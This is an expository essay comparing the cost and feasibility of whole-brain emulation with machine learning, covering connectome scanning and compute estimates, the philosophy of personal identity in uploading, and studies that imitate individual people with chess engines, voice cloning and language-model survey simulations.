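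For larger animals, researchers have only partial data and models. One team recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish as it behaved and then scanned the same animal's brain. Modellers badly need both kinds of data from one animal but rarely get them. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that models of the mouse brain cover only certain regions, such as a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. It expects full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades.

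In 2026 nobody could buy from an emulation any of the work that language models were already doing.

It is less clear that machine learning was *cheaper* to develop. Schons thinks that a good emulation of a fly or a young fish would cost about $100 million, a mouse about $1 billion and a human tens of billions, though the mouse and human emulations could easily cost ten times as much. djbinder estimates that AI research and development costs $100 billion to $200 billion a year. One year of that spending may therefore exceed the cost of the first human emulation.

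That comparison is too favorable to emulation, however. The AI spending pays for a whole industry's products, while Schons is guessing at the price of something nobody yet knows how to build. One large unknown is the cost of finding the rules by which neurons change, and nobody knows how many measurements that would take. djbinder estimates that a million measurements on lab-grown neurons would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

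### Making: the price of a wiring map

Wiring maps have become much cheaper per neuron. The 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million for some 300 neurons. Recent maps of flies and young fish cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030.

The table shows what these prices mean for mammals. The budgets are the ones that the summary uses as thresholds.

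| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $100 per neuron | Budget | Price per neuron the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $1 billion | about $14 |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $100 billion | about $1.16 |

Even $100 per neuron is currently too low for a mammal, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches. Checking a fly neuron takes a person 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Schons estimates that checking alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that checking a whole mouse brain by hand might take 100,000 years of work. The $1 billion budget is therefore realistic only if software does nearly all of the checking.

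The figures djbinder gives for imaging a human brain differ greatly depending on the microscope. Twenty electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one this way would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

The cheaper method is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel. With the most advanced version, one microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours, a rate of about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Another type of microscope is 56 times as fast, which would reduce this to 16,000. Finishing in one year would require 16,000 of these microscopes, which at up to $250,000 each would cost about $4 billion.

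The $4 billion figure depends on equipment that doesn't exist yet, because nobody has combined the speed of the faster microscopes with the sharpness needed to trace dense wiring. The figure also leaves out storage, which djbinder puts at about $2.4 billion for a year at cloud prices, even with the images compressed a hundredfold. And it allows for almost no human checking. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron in a sample of human cortex, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

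Every new person needs their own scan because a lifetime of experience shapes the synapses, so much of the wiring can't be inferred from the person's genome or someone else's scan. Zanichelli and colleagues report that even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. Extrapolating from the mouse, Schons expects the first person to cost about $100 billion and each further person to cost tens of billions.

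For a capability target, though, one scan of one capable person might be enough, and all the copies would share its cost.

### Running: how an hour comes to cost $40,000

Simplified models of small brains cost little to run. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account of a simplified model of the whole male fly nervous system, reports that the model runs on a consumer graphics card at 1.46 times the speed of a real fly. But a human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as that fly.

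djbinder worked out a figure for the human brain in the 2026 LessWrong post. The estimate is rough, and an AI model produced part of it. djbinder wrote the main text with help from Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. They measure computing power in H100s, a type of chip that many AI companies use. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The starting point is a fairly detailed model that updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. Each of the 170 trillion synapses takes 8 operations per update, or 80,000 a second. Together with the neurons, which add only about 2 per cent, that makes 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). An H100 manages about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> on this kind of work, so the model would need about 209,000 chips.
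2. This model can't form lasting memories. Adding rules for long-term learning roughly doubles the arithmetic, to 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, and brings the memory it needs to about 5 petabytes.
3. A typical neuron fires only a few times a second at most, so nearly all the synapse updates change nothing. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, the total arithmetic falls by a factor of perhaps 25, to 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.
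4. Storing numbers with fewer digits doubles the speed of each chip and reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes. The arithmetic now needs only about 9,000 chips.
5. The chips also have to hold the whole model in memory. Each holds 80 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them. djbinder assumes that the program can also discard many of the weakest synapses, which cuts the memory to about 2 petabytes. That would fill 25,000 chips, and djbinder rounds this to 20,000.
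6. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour.

The appendix gives about 5,000 chips for step 4, apparently because it counts the gain from shorter numbers twice. This doesn't change the result, because memory determines how many chips the model needs.

Step 5 is the least certain, because nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after losing its weak synapses. The cost is about $80,000 an hour if the model needs those synapses, and might fall to $20,000 an hour if it can lose most of them. Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips for a human brain, with much simpler neurons, but the two estimates aren't independent, because djbinder relies heavily on the report that Schons led.

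Real simulations have been much less efficient. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, with wiring extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so an hour of brain activity would have taken about 1.7 million chip-hours. That is more than 80 times djbinder's figure, although the chips were weaker.

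A skilled office worker costs about $200 an hour. An emulation working at human speed would cost 200 times as much, or about $40,000 an hour. It might run up to five times as fast on the same chips, which would lower the cost of an hour's work to $8,000, still 40 times the cost of the worker.

Language models are much cheaper than either. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. djbinder puts the 2026 price of leading models at $10 to $30 per million tokens, so the memo costs between 3 and 9 cents. An emulation that spent three hours on it at human speed would cost $120,000, over a million times as much. The memo price leaves out the tokens a model uses while it reasons, which providers also charge for, but even a hundred times as many tokens would cost $3 to $9.

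The cost of running each copy would also soon exceed its share of the scan's cost. At $40,000 an hour, running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year. djbinder uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if nobody used the chips for anything else. If a $100 billion scan were divided among those 2,000, each one's share would be $50 million, about the cost of running it for seven weeks.

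### What could narrow the gap

Simpler neuron models would reduce the arithmetic but would do little to reduce the number of chips, because memory determines how many chips are needed and most of the memory goes to synapses.

A bigger saving is possible if a computer can do the brain's work without reproducing its biology. djbinder cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s might be enough, roughly a thousandth of what the emulation needs. Fifteen H100s could do this for $30 an hour, well below the cost of the office worker. But they hold only 1.2 terabytes in memory, and the wiring of one brain takes about two petabytes. A program that fit on them would leave out nearly all of the wiring, so it would hardly be an emulation.

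Developers could also compress an emulation by training a smaller network to imitate it. The activity of each brain region, if they could train on it, would give the network plenty of data. If they had only the emulation's words and actions, they would have to run it for much longer to get as much information. djbinder guesses that compression would work for predicting a person's responses over the next few seconds, but is much less confident about how someone's thoughts and beliefs develop over months or years. A network might have to learn that from years of emulated life, at $70 million to $350 million a year, depending on how fast the emulation runs.

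Whether the smaller network would still be the same person is a separate question. For someone who only wants work done, the problem is that a laboratory would have to build the full emulation first, only to end up with a trained network. That network would compete with ones trained directly for the task, and djbinder points out that it would inherit the inefficiencies of human thinking.

AI could do more to reduce the cost of scanning. Google's PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons, cuts the human work of checking by a factor of about 80. A human brain would still need nearly four billion hours of checking, down from 300 billion, so the software has to get much better. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is working on the same problem by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, which makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart.

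Some steps would stay slow however good the software became. The tissue needs several weeks of chemical treatment, and neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. djbinder thinks that even superintelligent AI would probably need more than a year to produce a human emulation. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Cheaper scans would not reduce the cost of running an emulation. Any AI good enough to transform brain scanning could also probably do much of the work people wanted emulations for.

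### Whether funding explains the lead

Machine learning has had far more money and people than brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. djbinder guesses that the field gets at most tens of millions of dollars a year, which would mean AI research and development gets thousands of times as much.

Some of emulation's failures may well be due to a lack of money. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists a complete worm project among the things $10 million or more could pay for, and an insect-scale emulation among those that would take $100 million or more. Nobody has set up the kind of organisation that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend to build a worm emulation, though critics often cite the lack of a working worm. djbinder, who is otherwise sceptical about emulation, agrees that funding on the scale of AI's would bring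 it about meaningfully sooner.

More money would not have removed every obstacle. No existing instrument can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, and Schons expects that none will in the near term. Modellers would have to infer much of the activity from the structure of dead tissue, a method that is still speculative. Even if the project succeeded, it would still have to pay to run the emulation.

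Machine learning also attracts more funding partly because companies could see useful results before they spent billions. AlexNet, for example, needed only two graphics cards. Emulation offers businesses much less before it is complete. A partial model of a fly is valuable to neuroscientists, but few businesses would buy one. A human emulation would probably have to wait for a mouse project costing $1 billion or more.

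Machine learning reached broad capability first, as Tyler predicted, and by any of these estimates it is far cheaper to run than emulation. This doesn't prove that the analogy with flight was the reason. Cheap chips, a vast supply of existing text and unequal funding could have produced the same result even if the best aeroplanes had been copies of birds. The running cost of emulation is the best evidence for the analogy, because most of the $40,000 an hour pays for memory to hold synapses that nobody yet knows how to leave out safely.

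## When the aim is a particular person's mind

Comparing emulations with language models on price assumes that the customer wants a capability, as in Premise 4, rather than a particular person's mind. If the customer only wants a memo, emulation has already lost, since a language model can write one for a tiny fraction of what an emulation would charge.

### A pigeon or that pigeon

Suppose somebody's homing pigeon has died. If the owner kept it to carry mail, an aeroplane can replace it. If the owner likes having a pigeon in the loft, an aeroplane won't help, but another pigeon will. If the owner misses that particular pigeon, neither will be enough.

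Wanting mail carried is a capability target, and missing one particular bird corresponds to a specific-mind target. Wanting a pigeon in the loft corresponds to a generic-mind target, which falls between the two. To meet it, a mind must work in a human way as well as perform, but it can be anyone's.

Suppose a pigeon costs $5 per letter and an aeroplane $1. The aeroplane undercuts the pigeon for the owner who wants mail carried, but not for the other two owners, because it wouldn't serve their purposes even if it were free. Cost matters to them only when they are choosing among things that would. The owner who wants a pigeon can compare breeders, but the owner who wants the dead bird has nothing to compare and may have to do without. Buyers can always go without, so a product can fail to sell even when nothing undercuts it.

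Something "sufficiently like" the original can also meet a specific-mind target, but people disagree about what is sufficient. If a breeder could produce an exact duplicate of the dead pigeon, with the same habits and the same memory of the way home, some owners would be content, while others would say that their bird was still dead. Philosophers distinguish between a type, such as a novel, and a token, such as one printed copy of it. Walker argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading a person would lose the token but save the type, and that saving the type may be worth the loss even to someone who cares about the token.

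### Grades of success

Sandberg and Bostrom divide success in brain emulation into levels. The first three are milestones on the way to an emulation: an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The last column of the table sorts the remaining levels by target, a classification that Sandberg and Bostrom do not make.

| Level | What the emulation has to achieve | Target |
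|---|---|---|
| 3. Functional | Basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or waking state | Some research |
| 4. Species generic | The full range of human behaviour and learning | Generic mind |
| 5. Individual | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most memories and skills kept | Specific mind, judged by likeness |
| 6a. Social role | All the tasks of some normally human job | Capability |
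| 6b. Mind | The kind of conscious experience the original brain would have had | Specific mind |
| 6c. Personal identity | A continuation of the original person | Specific mind, judged by survival |

Level 5 is a looser standard than it sounds, because it is comparative. For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom ask that people who know the original can recognise it in the emulation. An emulated pigeon could pass that test and still differ from the original in many ways, as long as it was more like the original than like any other pigeon.

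Level 6a differs from the other levels because a machine that is not an emulation could also do a human job. It depends on a specific mind only in its most demanding version, where people who know someone well can't tell the emulation's answers from that person's. An emulation reaches level 6c if the original person would have the same selfish reason to care about the emulation's future as about their own. Sandberg and Bostrom call levels 6a to 6c poorly understood and mainly examine the lower ones. They find it unclear whether an emulation that reached levels 4 and 5 would also reach levels 6a to 6c.

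Whether a particular person's mind can be emulated depends on how much detail a model can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some scale the finer detail stops mattering, as it does in a computer, where a programmer can ignore the electric currents and follow only the logic. A turbulent fluid has no such scale, and if the brain is like that, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected to need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations within each cell. John Fiala, a participant, thought that capturing an individual brain would require at least the spiking network. Others thought the model would also need the voltages and ion channels of each neuron.

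### Sorting the proposed uses

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum finds only two proposed goals for emulation, superintelligence and immortality. He notes that an emulation could achieve the first and fail at the second. Other proposed uses fall between the two.

Medical research mostly has a generic-mind target. Someone studying how a drug affects memory needs a model that responds as brain tissue does, so a program that only scores well on memory tests would be useless. The model could be based on almost anybody's brain, so one scan could serve many laboratories. A company that only wants a drug that works has a capability target and might get the drug from an AI system that contains no model of a brain.

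Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, considers medical uses ranging from implants that replace part of a brain to a prosthesis for all of it. It holds that success would require preserving the patient's subjective sense of self as well as cognitive ability. A patient with a failing brain wants to remain the same person, so a replacement that was merely more intelligent would not help.

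Trusted judgement is harder to classify. Some people hope to copy a few trustworthy individuals so that the copies can supervise powerful AI. If the trust depends on one person's record, this is a specific-mind target. Others want an emulation as a working sample of human values, which is a generic-mind target. Aeroplane-like designs may not serve either purpose, but living people often would. Hiring a trusted adviser would cost far less than running a copy of her, at least until the work requires more hours than she has. Researchers can also interview living people about their values without dissecting their brains. If the builders got the copy's learning rules slightly wrong, its judgement might drift until it was no longer trustworthy.

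Someone who wants brain emulation for labour needs only certain capabilities, but someone who wants it for survival needs a particular person's mind to continue. For that purpose, a working emulation of a stranger is as useless as an AI engineered without copying a brain.

### Hanson's copied workers

Hanson gives the fullest account of emulations as labour, and an early version appears in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). He imagines that engineers learn to model small parts of the brain before anyone can write software with human-level intelligence. Emulations, which he calls "uploads", then become valuable workers.

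In his example, somebody offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If wages are high, she might agree even though the copy would start out in debt for its computer. As long as wages stay above her minimum, more copies are worth making. Wages for contract lawyers therefore fall close to the lowest that any one suitable upload will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of her.

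The copies in this story need not be the original lawyer, or even feel anything. Hanson asks for a model good enough to reproduce the same general behaviour. He accepts that some people will doubt whether it has feelings, but the clients only need their contracts. Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, goes further and expects emulations to differ only modestly from other AI in practice, because employers would choose to copy robot-like people.

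The precedents of flight and chess, however strong or weak, therefore count against this economy. Hanson more or less says so. He expects big money to flow into uploads only "without A.I.", and he writes that the upload era would end if human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs.

He also hoped uploads would need much less hardware than now seems likely. In one calculation he assumed a brain model would need 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory. In 2026 djbinder estimated that one would need about 1,200 times as much arithmetic and 16 times as much memory.

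The people who volunteer to become uploads may have a different aim from the investors. Hanson points out that an upload could store back-ups of itself and reinstall the latest one after an accident, which would bring "near immortality for those who could afford it". In his economy, investors pay for the scan because they want the upload's abilities, and a volunteer who wants their own mind preserved gets the chance of a much longer life.

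### Would the emulation be the person?

The volunteer gains nothing from that bargain if the upload is somebody else. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether an emulation would be conscious from whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish suddenly when a single neuron was swapped, which seems extremely unlikely, or fade gradually. If it faded, the person would at some point have lost, say, all experience of colour while sincerely insisting that nothing was different. Chalmers finds this hard to take seriously and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

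Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living neurons can still accept one of these strange outcomes. Chalmers' argument also applies only to a copy that matches the original component by component. It doesn't show that a smaller network trained to imitate an emulation's behaviour would be conscious, so a customer who relies on it can't accept every money-saving shortcut.

A conscious copy might still be a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kind of experiences. If somebody kills Chalmers, the twin's survival does not save him. So even a perfect copy of the brain's organisation doesn't guarantee that the original person survives, and philosophers disagree about what else survival requires.

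Biological theories hold that a person survives only if their brain or living body does. If so, a person could not survive as an emulation, however accurate the scan. The emulation would not be that person, just as an aeroplane is not a pigeon.

On psychological theories, a person survives only if their memories and other mental states are continuous, with later ones arising from earlier ones in the right way. An emulation could meet this requirement. Its builders could leave out whatever has no effect on the person's psychology, but they would have to get the rules of learning right. A wiring diagram also lacks the brain's chemistry, as Mandelbaum points out. People see themselves as calm or energetic, for example, and he asks whether a sluggish copy of a very energetic person would really be that person.

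Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them, within certain limits. Suppose a scanner could copy a man called Dave without harming him. The living Dave would be the closest continuer, and the digital one would be only a copy. If the scan destroyed his brain, the digital Dave would be the closest continuer. Many people find this odd, because whether the digital Dave is Dave then depends on what happened to something else, the original brain.

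Chalmers uses the same case to argue against survival. The digital Dave does not seem to be Dave while the original is alive, so it is hard to see how destroying the original could make him Dave.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the psychological connection between the earlier person and the later one, rather than identity. He considered a brain whose two halves surgeons move into separate bodies, each of which goes on functioning well. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other, yet it would be strange to regard this double success as death. The psychological connection can hold for two people at once. It can also be stronger or weaker, so on this view a copy that kept most of someone's memories and character would preserve much of what matters. The required accuracy then depends on how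 much loss the customer will accept. Parfit also thought that any reliable cause could supply the connection, which would leave room in principle for methods other than copying the brain's mechanism.

### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest method. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems very natural to say that he survives the first month and each later one. After 100 months his brain would be entirely artificial and, by the same reasoning, he would still be Dave. If so, he would presumably also survive if the surgeons did it over hours or seconds, and it is hard to say why replacing everything at once should be different.

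A critic can reply that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave dies a little each month, or that the intermediate stages are what preserve his identity. Chalmers considers the second reply the best one to the last step of the argument. He leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive scanning, but he would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement.

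Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent as far as identity is concerned. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, rejects the whole idea of uploading. He argues that it could work only if a mind were an abstract object, like the text of a book, which can exist in many copies. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular thing, so he thinks Chalmers' argument fails.

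If gradual replacement is necessary, emulation becomes much harder. A laboratory that slices up a dead brain can simplify its model afterwards, but a replacement part has to work immediately among living neurons, so surgeons would have to match each part's inputs and outputs closely. They would also have to work quickly, since replacing every neuron in a human brain over 100 months would mean replacing about 330 a second. The methods that can map synapses in 2026 all require dead tissue, so they could not be used for gradual replacement.

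*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about uploading, the replacement of a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and 27.5 per cent that it is survival. Yet the most popular theory of personal identity in the survey was the psychological theory, which is the most favourable to uploading. It drew 43.7 per cent, against 19.1 per cent for the biological theory.

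The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, and only 40.1 per cent called that death. Teletransportation raises the same puzzle about copies as uploading but leaves the person with an ordinary brain, so doubts about machine consciousness may explain part of the difference. A vote doesn't settle the question, but anyone selling uploading as survival would need customers who disagree with most of these philosophers.

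### Who would pay for survival?

Even if no cheaper technology can keep a particular person alive, cheap AI could make emulation harder to fund by taking the work that copies would have done. In Hanson's economy, investors recover the cost of a scan from the wages of the copies. If a scan cost $20 billion and they made 100,000 copies, each copy would have to earn back $200,000. But if a language model can do the same work for a few dollars, the copies will not earn enough to pay for their own computers, and nobody will lend money to create them. A customer who wants only to survive will then have to find the whole $20 billion.

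That customer also has to pay the running costs, about $350 million a year, with no wage to cover them. If investments returned 4 per cent a year after inflation, keeping one person running indefinitely would take a fund of nearly $9 billion. Fewer emulations would also mean fewer customers to share the development cost. Cheap AI could raise the running cost, because the owner of 20,000 chips can rent them to AI companies instead.

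On the other hand, AI may make emulation much cheaper to develop by helping to trace neurons and find the rules that govern their behavior. If AI also led to much better chips that cut the running cost a thousandfold, a year would cost about $350,000, and the fund would shrink to about $9 million. Most people have far less than that, but many thousands of people could afford it.

AI could also increase what people can spend. Hanson expected uploads to reduce wages but raise total wealth, so people who owned shares and other property would gain even if they stopped working. He advised readers to save and diversify their investments, and said the same advice applied if AI came first. People who own little would not benefit in this way unless governments shared the gains.

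People who want emulation in order to survive can also wait for it. An employer who needs contracts this year will use whatever is available, but someone who wants to survive can pay to have their brain preserved at death, in the hope that a later laboratory will scan it cheaply. Chalmers notes that people with enough money or suitable insurance can already arrange this, although nobody knows whether freezing keeps enough information. If it does, emulation could find customers even if it arrives long after AI has taken over the work.

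It is uncertain how many there would be. In the 2020 survey, 44.9 per cent of philosophers said they would choose immortality or leaned towards it, and 41.3 per cent said they would not or leaned against it. Some of those who want it might also prefer medicine to emulation. If AI led to treatments that kept an ageing brain healthy, the treatments would serve the same purpose without raising any doubt about whether the survivor was the original person.

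## Imitating a particular person from recorded behaviour

A developer might be able to reproduce a particular person without scanning their brain, by training a program on records of what the person has said and done until it responds as they would. This would be functional engineering aimed at a specific mind. If it worked, machine learning could replace emulation even for some customers who want a particular person.

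Chess is good for measuring how well a program imitates a particular person, because websites have recorded billions of games by players at every skill level, and researchers can count how often the program picks the move that the person picked.

### Strength and likeness in chess

Maia is a chess program with a neural network similar to AlphaZero's, but it learned which moves people play, not which moves win. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million online games between players in one narrow band of ratings. The researchers tested every version on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out the first few moves of each game and any moves made in a hurry.

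Maia predicted the person's move between 46 and 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 to 41 per cent for versions of Stockfish and at most 46 per cent for versions of Leela. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on.

Websites usually make an engine easier to beat by limiting how far ahead it searches, but this doesn't make it play like a weaker person. Of the 15 versions of Stockfish tested, the one that searched furthest ahead best predicted human moves, even those of fairly weak players. Adding a small amount of search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

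A newer network design can imitate human chess players or play to win, depending on its training. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained it on human games to make Maia-3, which matched 57.1 per cent of human players' moves in a test where the original Maia matched 51.6 per cent. They also used the design in the chess engine Leela and trained it to win, which added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength.

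Playing well and playing like a given player are therefore different goals. Stockfish is better for finding the best move and Maia is better for practising against a typical club player, but neither use requires a model of anyone's brain.

### From players in general to one player

To imitate individuals, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took a trained Maia and continued its training on one person's games, a step known as fine-tuning. They did this for 400 people who had each played at least 20,000 games online. The personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the best general Maia did. The gain depended heavily on how many games the player had left behind:

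| Games by the player | General Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

This modest gain was enough to identify people. The researchers took 100 games by one of the 400 players, ran all the personal models on them, and chose the model that matched the most moves. That model belonged to the right player 98 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent for guessing.

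A rough calculation shows why so small an edge is enough. At 40 moves a game, 100 games contain about 4,000 moves by one player. If a model matches about half of them, luck typically shifts its score by

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000) ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points. The right model's lead of 4 or 5 points is at least five times that.

Identifying a player is much easier than imitating one. A personal model that reliably identifies its player still fails to predict more than 40 per cent of that player's moves. Much of the identifying evidence also comes from each player's favourite openings. Without the first 15 moves by each side, the models identified the right player only 55 per cent of the time. Mistakes were especially revealing. When the researchers used only serious blunders, from all stages of the game, accuracy was 98.9 per cent, slightly higher than with all moves.

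Few people leave such a long record. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1 per cent of players on the website Lichess have played that many. Their method needs only 20 games. It learns from a varied group of players with long records, finds the one most similar to the new player, and adjusts that player's model to fit. Accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent, so data about other people can partly make up for missing data about the person being copied.

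The strongest players have been harder to imitate. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues got smaller gains in early attempts with grandmasters, perhaps because the best players tend to choose nearly optimal moves, so there is less individual style to learn. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) had a similar result with 16 champions, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. Fine-tuning raised the average share of matched moves only from 45.0 to 45.5 per cent.

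### Measuring a champion's style

Sogliuzzo and colleagues think that counting matched moves is too strict, because a person might play differently in the same position on another day. They propose a measure that compares overall patterns of play:

1. They describe each move by the board before and after it, which takes 2,304 numbers.
2. A neural network compresses these to 128 numbers, and a second program places each move on a flat map, with similar moves close together.
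3. They divide the map into 225 squares and record what share of the moves falls in each square, for the champion (P) and for the model (Q).
4. They calculate how far apart P and Q are with a formula called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) is the sum of P × log<sub>2</sub>(P/M) over all the squares. The result is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If a champion's moves were split evenly between two squares and all the model's moves fell in one of them, the result would be 0.31.

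The measure can tell the champions apart, because two samples of the same champion's games differed by 0.046 on average and at most 0.069, while samples from different champions differed by at least 0.101. The general model differed from the champions by 0.159 on average. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.141, a much larger improvement than it made in matched moves. Adding search reduced it to 0.101, but cut matched moves from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent.

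The researchers warn that some of the improvement may come from smoothing. Search and the compression of moves onto a map could both blur the patterns and make them look more alike without capturing the champion's style. The sharp fall in matched moves makes this worry more serious, because a model could reproduce a champion's overall pattern of play and still choose the wrong move in most positions. Even with search, the average model was as far from its champion as the two most similar champions were from each other.

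### Copies that meet each other

A useful copy also has to behave correctly in situations missing from its training data. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested this with eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. He trained a model of each on games against other opponents and withheld all 1,609 games the eight had played among themselves. Then he made the models play each other and compared the results with the real games, using the total variation distance:

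TV = ½ × the sum of |P − Q|

P and Q are the shares of games in each category, such as each family of openings. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

One training method reduced the distance between the models' openings and the players' real openings from 0.555 to 0.437. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. But this method did not make the wins, draws and losses more realistic. Another method improved those slightly, from 0.164 to 0.150, but barely helped with the openings.

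The measured distance overstates the models' remaining error in openings, because some pairs had played only 25 real games. Hanna estimates that samples of this size would produce a distance of about 0.32 even if the models were exactly right. His models had learned something about how these players would play against each other, but he tested only openings and results.

### Cloning a voice

Engineers have imitated voices both by copying how the vocal tract produces sound and by matching the sound itself. In 1962 John Kelly and Carol Lochbaum of Bell Laboratories modelled the vocal tract as a row of short tubes of different widths and calculated how sound reflects at each join. Later models took the shape of a speaker's mouth and throat from MRI scans. To copy a particular person's voice this way, a developer needs scans of that person and has to work out how they move their tongue, lips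 and jaw.

Microsoft's VALL-E, from 2023, could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording, without a model of the throat. It had learned how speech sounds follow one another from 60,000 hours of speech by thousands of people, and it used the recording as a guide to how the new voice should sound.

A program can't learn from three seconds of speech how somebody laughs or pronounces an unusual name, so it has to fill such gaps with what it learned from other speakers. A clone made from a longer recording could still be good enough for an audiobook, or for a patient about to lose the ability to speak, and much cheaper than a simulated throat. A surgeon who wants to know how removing part of a patient's tongue would change their speech needs the simulation, because nothing in the clone corresponds to a tongue.

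### Answering questions as a real person

Language models can imitate people over a wider range of subjects. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions, and they also filled in surveys. The researchers then gave a language model what one person had said and asked it to answer further questions as that person. These are the results on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, from a 2026 revision of the paper that used the model Claude Opus 5.5:

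| Source of the answers | Share that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer when asked again, so the last row sets a realistic ceiling for the test, which the chess studies of matched moves lack. The best of these simulations closed two-thirds of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as they matched their own.

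The simulations did badly at predicting how participants played games with real money, in which they could share, cooperate or keep the money. Adding interviews and surveys to the demographic facts did not improve the predictions, and the simulated people's choices were closer than the real people's to those that would earn them the most. Interviews may show what people believe about themselves but not how they act when generosity costs them money.

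Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the resulting "digital twin" with the person in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20 across 164 measures, so the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher or lower answers than others.

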